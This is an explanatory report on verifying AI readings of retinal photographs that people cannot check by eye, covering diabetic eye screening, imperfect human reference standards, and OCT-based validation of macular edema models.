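# How to verify AI judgments that people cannot check by eye: lessons from retinal screening

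## Retinal screening and claims that people cannot check by eye

Retinal screening is the routine photographing of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to find disease before it harms a person's sight. Its main target is diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the retina's blood vessels. Roughly 30% of people with diabetes have it, according to a review of AI screening in Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists, and it is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. Screening programmes have long relied on graders, people trained to judge disease from retinal photographs. In some places AI models now do part of that work. Researchers have also trained models to estimate things from the same photographs that no grader would think to look for, such as a person's sex or chance of a heart attack.

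An AI model's reading of a retinal photograph can be hard to check. Suppose a model classifies the centre of a patient's retina as swollen, but an ophthalmologist (a doctor who specialises in eyes) sees a healthy retina in the same photograph. The model may have responded to a trace too faint for a human eye, or it may be wrong, and a longer look at the photograph will not settle which. Someone still has to decide whether to send the patient to hospital. Believing a wrong output leads to a needless appointment and some worry, while dismissing a correct one could lead to some loss of sight. The usual safeguard for AI in medicine is to have a qualified person review each output, but here the reviewer has no evidence to judge it by.

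Retinal screening is a useful test case because it produces millions of images in a standard format, and AI judgments about them can be checked against other instruments, medical records and later events, without relying on anyone's reading of the photograph. Clinics also have years of experience with automated grading, which Scotland's national programme adopted in 2011.

### From photograph to referral

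England runs one of the best-documented programmes. It began in 2003, and in 2017–18 it screened 2.2 million people, 82.7% of those invited. Diabetic retinopathy had been the most common cause of certified blindness among working-age people in England for at least half a century, but according to the Retinal Physician review, it no longer was by 2009–10.

The National Health Service (NHS) invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to eye screening at least once every two years. Its *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* (2025) describe an appointment of about half an hour. Staff test the person's vision on a letter chart and put drops in each eye to widen the pupil. They then take two flat colour photographs, called fundus photographs, of the retina at the back of each eye. One centres on the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision, and the other on the optic disc,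 where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

A grader, usually not a doctor, then goes through the images. In England, graders use a form to tick the individual features they find, rather than writing down an overall impression, and rules in the software turn the ticks into a grade. The *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025) sets out those rules. R0 means no retinopathy. A single microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a small vessel, is enough for R1, background retinopathy. R2 needs more, such as eight or more blot haemorrhages, or veins that look like strings of beads. R3A, active proliferative retinopathy, means there are abnormal new vessels or signs of their effects, such as fresh bleeding in front of the retina. A separate grade covers the macula, M1 if it shows disease that needs further care and M0 if not. Other countries use other scales. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease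 Diagnostics* (2026) describes a five-level international scale and a 15-step scale that researchers prefer for clinical trials.

In retinal screening, one person's reading is rarely final. A second grader reviews positive and uncertain cases, and an ophthalmologist settles disagreements and complex findings. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (Babić, Tomić and colleagues, 2026) treats this arrangement as integral to quality control. In England, a clinical lead or senior grader also sets the final grade when earlier graders have found disease that needs referral.

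The next step depends on the grade. People with R0 or R1 and a clear macula return to routine screening. Those with lower-risk R2 go to a surveillance clinic, which photographs their eyes more often. People with higher-risk R2 get a routine hospital referral, and those with R3A get an urgent one. Under the NHS guidance on surveillance pathways, *Diabetic eye screening* (2024), services should issue at least 95% of urgent referrals within two weeks. If nobody can take a usable photograph, an examiner looks directly into the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light.

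### What the photograph and the OCT scan show

A fundus photograph shows the colour and shape of vessels, spots of blood, and exudates, the yellowish deposits that leaking vessels leave behind. It does not measure depth, which is needed to assess diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina that threatens sight in people with diabetes. Graders working from photographs therefore rely on surrogate markers, visible signs that tend to accompany the swelling. An exudate within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the fovea, the centre of the macula, is enough for a grade of M1. A microaneurysm or haemorrhage in the same area counts only if the person's best vision in that eye is also 6/12 or worse, where 6/12 means reading at 6 metres what most people can read at 12.

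Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures depth directly. It produces a cross-section of the retina, in which a grader can see fluid-filled cysts, thickening or a change in the contour of the fovea. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Using OCT eye scans in post screening pathway* (2024), OCT can identify some features of treatable disease more accurately than a standard photograph. England uses OCT in surveillance clinics but not in routine screening. The committee expected around 60,000 people to receive regular scans, a small fraction of those who have photographs.

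The English programme already has a rule for swelling that the photograph does not reveal. *Optical coherence tomography (OCT) in diabetic eye screening (DES) surveillance clinics* (2025) requires a final grade of M1 if the OCT scan is borderline or positive because of diabetic disease of the macula, even if the photograph contains no surrogate marker. But a person with a clean photograph normally goes back to routine screening without a scan, so the rule can only catch hidden swelling in people who are already attending a surveillance clinic.

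### Counting right and wrong answers

How often a test is right depends on which people you count. The table below applies one test to 1,000 people with diabetes. In it, 12.2% of them have referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to send someone on for further care, which is the share the Retinal Physician review gives for England. The test's sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) come from the trial of the first autonomous system that US regulators authorised. That trial defined disease by a different scale, so the counts are an illustration, not an estimate for England.

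| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 106 | 82 | 188 |
| Test clears the person | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 106 of 122, or 87%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 796 of 878, or 91%. Both are calculated from people whose disease status is already known. A patient who has just tested positive wants a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. In the table it is 106 of 188, or 56%.

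Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a group of 1,000 people where only 2% have it, the same test would flag 17 of the 20 people with the disease and 91 of the 980 without it. Fewer than one in six of those flagged would have the disease, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. This many false alarms is tolerable when the disease is visible, because a grader can review the flagged photographs and rule out most of them. When nobody can see the finding, a grader cannot tell the 82 false alarms in the table from the 106 true cases.

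Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. Pairing each of the 122 people in the table who have the disease with each of the 878 who do not gives 107,116 pairs. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the person with the disease has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. It is therefore the chance that the model scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A network that Gulshan and colleagues at Google described in 2016 reached 0.991 for referable retinopathy on one set of test images. Since the AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, most of the people a model flags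 can be healthy even if its AUC is excellent.

The table has no row for ungradable images, which are photographs too poor for the model or a grader to judge. Babić and colleagues put the usual rate at 3% to 10%, and higher among elderly people and those with cataracts. If researchers exclude patients with ungradable images, their results come from a group that is easier to screen than the patients a clinic sees.

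### Three kinds of claim

In this report, a claim is a statement that a clinic takes from a model's output. The evidence needed to confirm a claim depends on whether a person can see what it describes in the photograph and whether what it describes has happened yet.

Many claims concern visible disease that graders often miss, such as a microaneurysm a few pixels wide. The English quality standard requires graders to find more than 85% of referable disease, so they can meet it while missing nearly 15%. They do better on the most urgent grade. In a large comparison in north-east London, primary graders identified 96.4% of active proliferative cases. When a model flags a photograph that a grader has passed, a second grader can look for the lesion, and an ophthalmologist can examine the eye if doubt remains. This confirmation is as reliable as the graders' own judgement, and it rests on evidence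 that people can see.

Other claims concern hidden facts, which are true of the patient today but which graders cannot see in the photograph, such as the thickness of the retina or the patient's sex. Adding more graders will not help, however expert they are. These claims have to be checked against a source independent of the photograph, such as an OCT scan for thickness or the medical record for sex. Timing matters for anything that changes, since the retina's thickness may be different by the time of a scan months later. It also matters who gets the second measurement. If a clinic scanned only the 188 flagged people in the table, it would learn the positive predictive value but would not find the 16 people the test had missed. To estimate sensitivity, it would also have to scan at least a sample of those the test cleared.

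People can check some AI diagnoses of macular edema by eye, but not others. According to the Oslo pilot study *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, EyeArt, a system approved in both the United States and Europe, identifies macular edema by detecting hard exudates near the macula. A grader can look for the same exudates and agree or disagree. If a model reported edema in a photograph without exudates, a grader could not check the claim by eye, and only a scan or some other measurement of depth could confirm it.

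The remaining claims concern a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years. The event cannot be measured on the day of the photograph, so the direct check is to follow people until it happens or the period ends. This has to be done with groups, because one patient's outcome proves little. Among many people with a forecast risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the event, so one person staying well does not show that the forecast was wrong. Treatment can also interfere with the check, because a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

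Researchers often compare a model with an existing risk calculator instead of waiting ten years for outcomes. A US trial did this with CLAiR, a system that estimates heart risk from retinal photographs. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CLAiR System* (2026), researchers photographed participants' retinas at 10 sites and, at the same visit, collected the age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol that a standard calculator needs. Agreement with the calculator is useful, but it confirms only a hidden fact, the number the calculator would give today. It doesn't show whether people with high scores go on to have more heart attacks. Some models make claims about both the present and the future. *AI model uses retinal images to detect dementia and predict future risk* (Kim, 2026) describes a model that is meant to detect existing dementia and estimate the risk of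 developing it later. A clinical assessment could test the detection now, but testing the risk estimate would take years of follow-up.

### What the approved systems do

Most approved retinal systems detect visible disease. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 AI devices for analysing eye images with approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Of these, 24 only detect eye disease in fundus photographs, and 13 of the 24 look for diabetic retinopathy alone. Seven more measure structures in OCT scans, and one tracks the turnover of microaneurysms to help predict complications. Only four assess a person's general health, such as heart risk or "biological age", and two of those also detect eye disease.

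In November 2026 Mediwhale (2026), a South Korean company, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a system of the rarer sort, software that assesses cardiovascular risk from retinal images. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, calls it the first retinal AI tool with US approval for predicting ten-year risk, and cautions that clearance does not show that patients do better in the long run. When Ong and colleagues did their review, the company's heart-risk software already had European and Australian approval, and the strongest published evidence they found for it was retrospective, from data that already existed.

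Of the 131 studies in their review, only 11 were interventional, meaning the device's output affected patients' care, and all 11 tested devices that screen for diabetic retinopathy. The evidence on AI judgments about hidden facts and future events comes largely from studies in which no patient's treatment depended on the AI's answer.

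## Why agreement with human graders is not enough

Researchers usually score a retinal model by comparing its answers with those of human graders on the same photographs. The graders' answers are the reference standard, so researchers treat them as true and count every disagreement as the model's error. In *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, a study of primary care in India, an optometrist and an ophthalmologist graded the images and a senior retinal specialist settled their disagreements. The Oslo pilot, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, used the consensus of a team of professionals as its reference and found that EyeArt had a specificity of 72.6% for any retinopathy, which means the software flagged more than a quarter of the cases that the team had cleared. The specificity would be the same whether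 the software was wrong about all of those cases or had found some early lesions that the team overlooked.

### Scoring a good model against weaker graders

If graders with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, they find 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 healthy people. They flag 125 people in all and clear 875, including 20 who have the disease.

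A perfect model flags exactly the 100 people with the disease. Measured against the graders' answers, its sensitivity is 64%, because it flags 80 of the 125 people they flagged. Its specificity is 97.7%, because it clears 855 of the 875 people they cleared. All 65 of its apparent errors are the graders' mistakes. A model that copied the graders would score 100% on both measures while missing 20 people with the disease and wrongly flagging 45 without it.

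The perfect model's 64% is the graders' own positive predictive value, so it also depends on how common the disease is. If only 2% of people had the disease, the perfect model would score 25%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a general correction for readings by unreliable experts. Without this correction, measured sensitivity and specificity are too low, by an amount that depends on how common the abnormality is and how well the experts agree.

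Scoring a model against human graders can also overstate its accuracy. This can happen when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to misjudge the same people. A model may well share its graders' errors, because training adjusts it to reproduce their grades, including the mistakes. The table shows how four models score against the graders in the example.

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Sensitivity against graders | Specificity against graders |
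|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 64% | 97.7% |
| Repeats 10 of the graders' 20 misses and 20 of their 45 false alarms, with no other errors | 90% | 97.8% | 80% | 98.9% |
| As accurate as the graders, with unrelated errors | 80% | 95% | 53% | 93.3% |
| Copies the graders | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The model in the second row is worse than the perfect one but scores higher on both measures. The last two models are equally accurate, but their measured sensitivities differ by 47 percentage points.

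Correlated errors also affect claims that a model beats a human. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually caused limited bias in estimates of the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely matched those of the reference and the other's did not. Such bias could favor a grader who trained alongside the reference panel over a model, or a model trained on the panel's labels over an outside grader.

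The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) asks companies to use the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the comparison method is not a true reference standard. If a new test agrees poorly with such a method, the test may be better or worse, and according to the guidance there is "no statistical solution" for telling which.

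*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot project that tried two commercial tools on stored retinal images. One problem it lists is the use of human grading as the "gold standard", since graders may be too quick to refer images to a specialist. When a grader refers a healthy person and the tool correctly clears them, the comparison records a missed case. If the graders in the example wrongly flagged 90 healthy people instead of 45, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would drop from 64% to 47%. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the problem in the pilot is unclear.

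Some of that caution may be deliberate. A grader can refer a patient for a specialist to check without believing that disease is present. New Zealand also has its own grading scale, which does not map directly onto the American and British standards that most commercial tools are based on, so a tool and a grader could detect the same lesions but grade them differently.

### Adding votes and discussion

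An obvious remedy is to use more and better graders. Two Google studies from 2016 and 2017 measured how much this changes the reference standard, though they are too old to show what current models can do.

For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues had 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees grade 128,175 images for training and tuning, with three to seven grades for each image. For testing, they invited the ophthalmologists whose own grades had been most consistent. Eight of them graded 9,963 images from US screening sites without seeing one another's answers. An image counted as referable if at least half of them graded it referable.

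Any two of the eight ophthalmologists agreed about 96% of the time, but that figure is high mainly because more than nine in ten images were not referable. On the images that the majority called referable, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight agreed on only 19.6%. They also contradicted themselves on about 4% of the images they graded twice.

Gulshan and colleagues scored the same trained network against different numbers of human grades per image. With one grade per image instead of an average of 4.5, the network's specificity at 97% sensitivity appeared to drop by 36%. Collecting more grades per image for training did not improve performance. They concluded that extra grading effort should go into the images used for evaluation. They also acknowledged that the network might do worse on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss.

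When only one grader is right, a majority vote can give the wrong answer. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues replaced voting with adjudication, in which graders discuss a case until they agree. Three retinal specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, and settled on a grade. Their consensus put 210 images at moderate retinopathy or worse. Working alone, the specialists had found between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote found 88%, and discussion added the remaining 25 images.

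Three other ophthalmologists graded the same set, and a retinal specialist examined the 193 images on which their majority differed from the consensus. The main reason for the difference was a missed microaneurysm in 69 images. In another 39, it was disagreement over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, often dust or a lens flaw that recurred across many images. In 30 more, it was disagreement over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. The specialists also found that they had been applying different rules. Some had counted any hard exudate within two disc diameters of the fovea as referable macular edema, while the protocol's limit was one disc diameter.

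Krause and colleagues measured a larger gain from higher image resolution when they used the better reference, the consensus, instead of the majority vote. An earlier version of their model took in images 299 pixels square, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels square, it fills almost seven. When they scored networks on mild or worse retinopathy against the majority vote, higher resolution improved the AUC by only about 1%. Against the consensus, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The sharper images probably let the network detect small lesions that the majority had missed, and the majority's labels counted those detections as mistakes.

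However, adjudication is slow, and many datasets still lack it. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) used a public dataset in which only one person had graded each eye, and they list this as a limit on the score any model could reach.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

A cheaper design uses experts only for cases where the model and the ordinary grader disagree, ideally without telling them which answer came from the model. Dobson and colleagues recommend that health services review such disagreements. This makes sense for finding individual mistakes, but it is a flawed way to measure accuracy, as a large study in Thailand shows.

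*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared Google's model with 13 people who graded for the Thai national programme, one from each health region. Some were ophthalmologists and others were nurses or technicians. On 25,326 gradable images, the model had a sensitivity of 96.8% for moderate or worse retinopathy, against 73.4% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 98.0%. The graders would have failed to refer 73 of 602 images with severe or proliferative disease, and the model would have failed to refer 20.

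The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91% across the regions. If the least sensitive grader had set the reference standard, more than half of the model's correct detections in that region would have counted as false alarms.

Two retinal specialists regraded the images on which the model and the regional grader disagreed and at least one of the two had graded the disease as moderate or worse. Each specialist first graded alone, then they took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior specialist decided. But where the model and the regional grader had agreed, the researchers took the shared grade as true.

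If the model and the grader both miss a case, they agree, and no expert looks at it. The FDA guidance gives an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an imperfect older method agree on 211 people and differ on nine. A true reference standard shows that the new test was right about eight of those nine. If researchers correct only those nine results, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 cases, a sensitivity of 98%. But the 211 agreements include six people with the condition whom both tests missed and one healthy person whom both flagged. The new test's real sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86%.

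Correcting the disagreements can only raise the apparent agreement. According to the guidance, even replacing the experts with a coin flip would raise it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that statisticians typically advise against the method because of this bias.

The FDA's remedy is to check some of the agreements too, using a true reference standard. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues did part of this by sending the specialists a random 5% of the agreed images, 1,250 in all. The specialists upheld 96.2% of the shared grades for moderate or worse retinopathy. At an error rate of 3.8%, about 900 grades would be wrong among the agreed images that nobody re-examined. When the researchers applied that rate to those images, the model's sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%.

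The model still led by more than 20 points, so the ranking looks more reliable than either headline figure. Part of the drop after correction may reflect a stricter reading of borderline photographs, because most of the disputed cases were ambiguous and the specialists tended to grade them as more serious, as suits a screening programme. The specialists also read the same photographs as everyone else, so they could find oversights but not disease that leaves no visible trace.

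### Correcting the score by calculation

If researchers know how often the graders are wrong, they can try to calculate the model's true accuracy. Suppose the model flags *n* people, of whom *D* have the disease, and the graders flag *g* of those *n*. The graders in the example flag 80% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so *g* = 0.80*D* + 0.05(*n* − *D*). Rearranging gives *D* = (*g* − 0.05*n*) / 0.75. For the perfect model, *n* is 100 and *g* is 80, so *D* is 100, which is correct. A similar calculation for the people the model clears gives zero missed cases.

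The formula assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated to the model's. For the model that copies the graders, *n* and *g* are both 125, and *D* comes out at 158 sick people in a group of 125, which is obviously wrong. When the model and graders share fewer errors, the result can look reasonable. A model that is as accurate as the graders and shares 10 of their misses and 10 of their false alarms has a corrected sensitivity of 98%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

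*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of a tool that reads brain scans for stroke, applied this kind of correction. The researchers did not know how accurate their expert consensus was, so they drew 50,000 pairs of plausible values for the consensus's sensitivity and specificity and recalculated the tool's accuracy for each pair. They discarded draws that produced negative numbers of patients and reported how many remained. The recalculation shows how much the result depends on the quality of the reference, but it still assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors.

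*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) aims only to show that a model is more accurate than the average human labeller, without anyone knowing the right answers. If labellers tend to be right on the same examples, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. Under a further assumption, the model's agreement with their combined label gives a minimum for the model's accuracy. If that minimum is above the labellers' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average labeller, with a confidence that depends on the number of examples.

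The method does not certify the network in Gulshan and colleagues' test. The ophthalmologists agreed with each other 95.9% of the time, which caps their average accuracy at about 97.9%. The network, at its high-specificity setting, matched the majority on 97.5% of images, which is below that cap. The further assumption is also demanding, because with only two possible answers, the model must be right more than half the time on the cases that the combined label gets wrong. A model that has learned to repeat its graders' mistakes would fail that condition, and nobody could tell from the labels alone.

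### What a panel can repair

Panels are good at correcting lapses of attention. In Krause and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three specialists found 88% of cases, close to the roughly 87% expected if each had missed cases independently at their measured rate. Most of their misses therefore look like slips, in which one person overlooked a lesion that the other two saw. Discussion can correct more of these slips and settle inconsistencies, such as where the boundary between two grades lies or whether a recurring spot is dust.

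But the specialists discussed only the images they had disagreed on. If all three had missed the same faint lesion, the image would have entered the reference standard as healthy, and the model would have been marked wrong for detecting it. Having the panel discuss every image would reduce this risk if at least one member could see the lesion once it was pointed out.

Discussion among graders does not help when the photograph shows no sign of a condition. They will flag people with the condition and people without it at the same rate. The 0.75 in the correction formula is the difference between those two rates, so it becomes zero and the equation has no solution. A larger panel would only make the wrong answer look more certain, since its members would agree that the photograph was normal. Krause and colleagues met a version of this limit with diabetic macular edema, which their specialists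 judged by hard exudates. The researchers recommended adding OCT to the reference standard in future studies.

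## Checking a photograph with a better instrument

A team led by Google researchers later trained a model to predict from a flat photograph what an OCT scan of the same eye would show (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020, *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*). They scored the model and three retinal specialists against the scans rather than against anyone's reading of the photographs. At the same sensitivity, the model produced far fewer false alarms than the specialists. This is probably the clearest confirmed case of a model detecting something in a retinal photograph that specialists miss.

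### Why hard exudates mislead

Graders use hard exudates as a surrogate marker for edema because they are fat from the same leaking vessels that release the fluid that causes the swelling. But the fat can remain after the fluid has drained, and fluid can collect without leaving any fat. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had edema on OCT. In another, a third of the eyes with edema on OCT had no exudates or similar signs in the photograph.

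The exudate rule is also older than today's treatment, in which doctors inject drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes vessels leak. Most of the major trials of these drugs chose patients by the thickness of the retina on OCT and treated centre-involving edema, in which the swelling reaches the middle of the macula. A grader can therefore apply the exudate rule perfectly and still select the wrong patients for treatment.

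Agreement between graders does not help much here. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway* (2026), an ophthalmologist and a second grader, a nurse or optometrist, gave the same edema grade to 292 of 300 participants. OCT found edema in 37 people, but the photographs had revealed it in only 26.

### Training on scans instead of grades

Varadarajan and colleagues used records from the retina clinic of Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, where patients with diabetes had received both a photograph and a scan. They excluded eyes that had been treated and eyes with other conditions that could thicken the macula or confuse the diagnosis. They developed the model on 6,039 photographs from 4,035 patients and tested it on 1,033 photographs from 697 others.

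Two doctors measured the thickness of each retina on the OCT scan, placing a digital caliper by hand at the centre of the fovea. A thickness of 250 micrometres (a quarter of a millimetre) or more counted as centre-involving edema. A retinal specialist with 20 years' experience rechecked a random 5% of patients. The network received only the photograph and produced a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusted its parameters to bring that score closer to the label from the scan.

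On the test photographs, 27.2% of which came from eyes with edema, the model reached an AUC of 0.89. At a sensitivity of 85%, its specificity was 80%. The three specialists had sensitivities of 82–85% but specificities of 45–50%, so they flagged at least half of the eyes without edema, while the model flagged a fifth. With its cut-off lowered to match the specialists' specificity, the model found 96% of the eyes with edema.

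The researchers chose these cut-offs after the fact to match the model to the specialists, and a clinic that had to fix its cut-off beforehand might get less favourable results. But the model still outperformed the specialists when the researchers counted exudates at different distances from the fovea, and when they raised the thickness limit to 280 or 300 micrometres. The model's mistakes were also milder. Of the cases it missed, 35% were thinner than 275 micrometres, close to the limit, compared with 17% of those the specialists missed.

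The specialists' specificity was low partly because other doctors had already referred these patients to a retina clinic, and many would have had exudates whether or not their retinas were swollen. In the Norwegian screening population, photography had a specificity of 97%. The comparison also tests the exudate rule as much as the specialists' eyesight, so it doesn't show whether people could learn to do better from the same photographs.

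Other groups have trained models on scans in the same way. The American Academy of Ophthalmology summarises a study in which a model identified retinas thicker than 250 micrometres with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.91, depending on how the researchers measured thickness. Poor photographs and laser scars made it less accurate. The review *Deep learning and optical coherence tomography in glaucoma* (2022) describes a model for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The model estimated the thickness of the nerve fibre layer from photographs with an average error of about 7 micrometres.

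### Where the signal lies

To locate the signal, Varadarajan and colleagues blacked out all but a circle of each photograph and trained a new model on what remained. With a circle around the fovea a quarter of a disc diameter in radius, the model reached an AUC of 0.75. At a radius of one disc diameter, the AUC passed 0.85, close to the result for the full photograph. Circles centred on the optic disc had to extend 2.5 disc diameters before the AUC exceeded 0.8, and a circle that wide covers much of the distance to the fovea.

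The useful information is where it should be if the model is detecting swelling at the centre of the macula. This location makes it less likely that the model depends on a mark left by the camera or on signs of severe diabetes elsewhere in the eye. But each circle had its own model, so the experiment shows where the photographs contain useful information and only suggests that the original model uses it. The experiment also doesn't identify the visible change that indicates swelling.

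### The second test, on US photographs

The researchers then ran the model on 990 photographs from a US dataset, taken with a different camera. Its sensitivity fell to 57% and its specificity rose to 91%. Certified graders reading the same photographs had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 79%.

The drop in sensitivity is less alarming than it looks, partly because the two datasets defined edema differently. In Bangkok, doctors measured thickness at a single point, with a limit of 250 micrometres. In the US data, software in another manufacturer's scanner measured the central subfield, a small zone around that point, with a limit of 300 micrometres. Only 7.8% of the images, about 77, met that definition. The researchers also did not exclude eyes with other conditions, such as a membrane on the surface of the retina, that can thicken the macula without leaving exudates. They had again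 set the model's cut-off to match the graders' sensitivity, so the 57% mostly reflects how the graders did. A lower cut-off would have found more cases but raised more false alarms.

Comparing the model with the graders is still informative, because both read the same photographs and were judged by the same definition. Their sensitivity was nearly equal, but the graders wrongly flagged 21% of the images without edema and the model 9%. The sensitivity estimates are rough because there were so few cases (the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 47% to 69%), but the gap in specificity is well outside the margin of error.

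### What a positive result means at 27% and at 5%

The model's positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 61% in Bangkok to 35% in the US data. To see how much prevalence alone can do, hold sensitivity and specificity fixed and use this formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies it to 10,000 eyes, using the Bangkok results of 85% and 80% for the model and averages of 84% and 47% for the specialists.

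| | Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 2,295 | 1,460 | 61% |
| Specialists | 27% | 2,268 | 3,869 | 37% |
| Model | 5% | 425 | 1,900 | 18% |
| Specialists | 5% | 420 | 5,035 | 8% |

At 5%, which is closer to what a screening programme sees, more than four in five of the model's flags are wrong, so a health service would get a much lower figure in routine screening than the 61% in the Bangkok results. The model still does much better than the specialists, who would raise about 12 false alarms for each case they found, compared with between four and five for the model.

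If the US sensitivity and specificity held at 5% prevalence, the PPV would be 25% for the model and 12% for the graders. This calculation is crude, because specificity tends to differ between patient populations.

### A larger test in four countries

In *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema* (2022), Liu, Ali and colleagues rebuilt the model and tested it mainly on people from screening programmes. They developed it on about 1.17 million images, nearly all from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They fixed the cut-offs before running the model on the test sets, which removed the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

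The main test covered 3,060 eyes in Australia, India and Thailand, with OCT thickness as the reference standard.

| Test set | Model sensitivity | Graders' sensitivity | Model specificity | Graders' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 71% | 66% | 86% | 57% |
| India | 84% | 72% | 77% | 44% |
| Thailand | 100% | 77% | 66% | 78% |
| All three | 81% | 70% | 80% | 59% |

Overall, the model raised half as many false alarms as the graders and found more of the cases. In Thailand, however, its specificity was lower than the graders', though the difference could be due to chance. The model used the same cut-off in all three countries, and Liu and colleagues suggest that each site may need its own.

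They also ran the 2020 model, which had an original AUC of 0.89, on the new data. It scored 0.93 in Thailand, where its training photographs came from, but only 0.73 in Australia and 0.74 in India. The rebuilt model scored 0.96, 0.86 and 0.89, respectively. So photographs do carry information about swelling, as the first study found, but its model was not ready for use elsewhere. Confirming a model's readings with a good instrument at one hospital does not show that they will be accurate at another.

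A separate test used 698 eyes from the English screening programme that graders had flagged for suspected edema. Only 37 had centre-involving edema when judged by thickness, so the other 661 were false alarms. At a cut-off chosen for high sensitivity, the model still flagged all 37 and reduced the false alarms to 129. With so few cases, finding them all is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that misses one case in twelve would still find all 37 about 4% of the time. The test is also limited because its images came from Moorfields, which had supplied most of the training data, although from different patients.

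### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer results are less consistent. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Center-Involved Diabetic Macular Edema With Visual Impairment*, trained one model on photographs and another on OCT scans to find people whose edema had already reduced their vision. The photograph model had an AUC of 0.848 on its first test set, 0.756 in Singapore and 0.881 in Milan, while the OCT model had AUCs of 0.913, 0.949 and 0.828, respectively. The photographs clearly contain some of the information needed to find these people, but how much a model can extract seems to vary from clinic to clinic. The photograph model's Singapore estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.624 to 0.870.

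Some recent models score higher, but their scores support a weaker claim. Bressler, Aviv and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Screening for Diabetic Macular Edema Using Deep Learning*, report an AUC of 0.962 per patient, well above the 0.89 from Bangkok. But they trained and scored their model on grades that people had assigned by looking for hard exudates, and Retina Today, a magazine for retina specialists, noted in September 2026 that the model probably relies on exudates too. In a small additional test on 50 patients whose status the researchers knew from OCT, the model found 15 of the 19 cases and cleared 29 of the 31 people without edema.

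A larger model does not solve this problem. Arellano and Orlando (2025), in *Evaluating Fundus-Specific Foundation Models for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection*, compared two large models pre-trained on retinal images with a small general-purpose network, and the small one did as well or better in most tests. Its heatmaps, which mark the regions that most influence an output, highlighted hard exudates. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 93.0% for edema, but this was measured against an ophthalmologist's reading of the images, so it doesn't show how many of the retinas were swollen. Five of the system's eight misses involved faint, isolated exudates.

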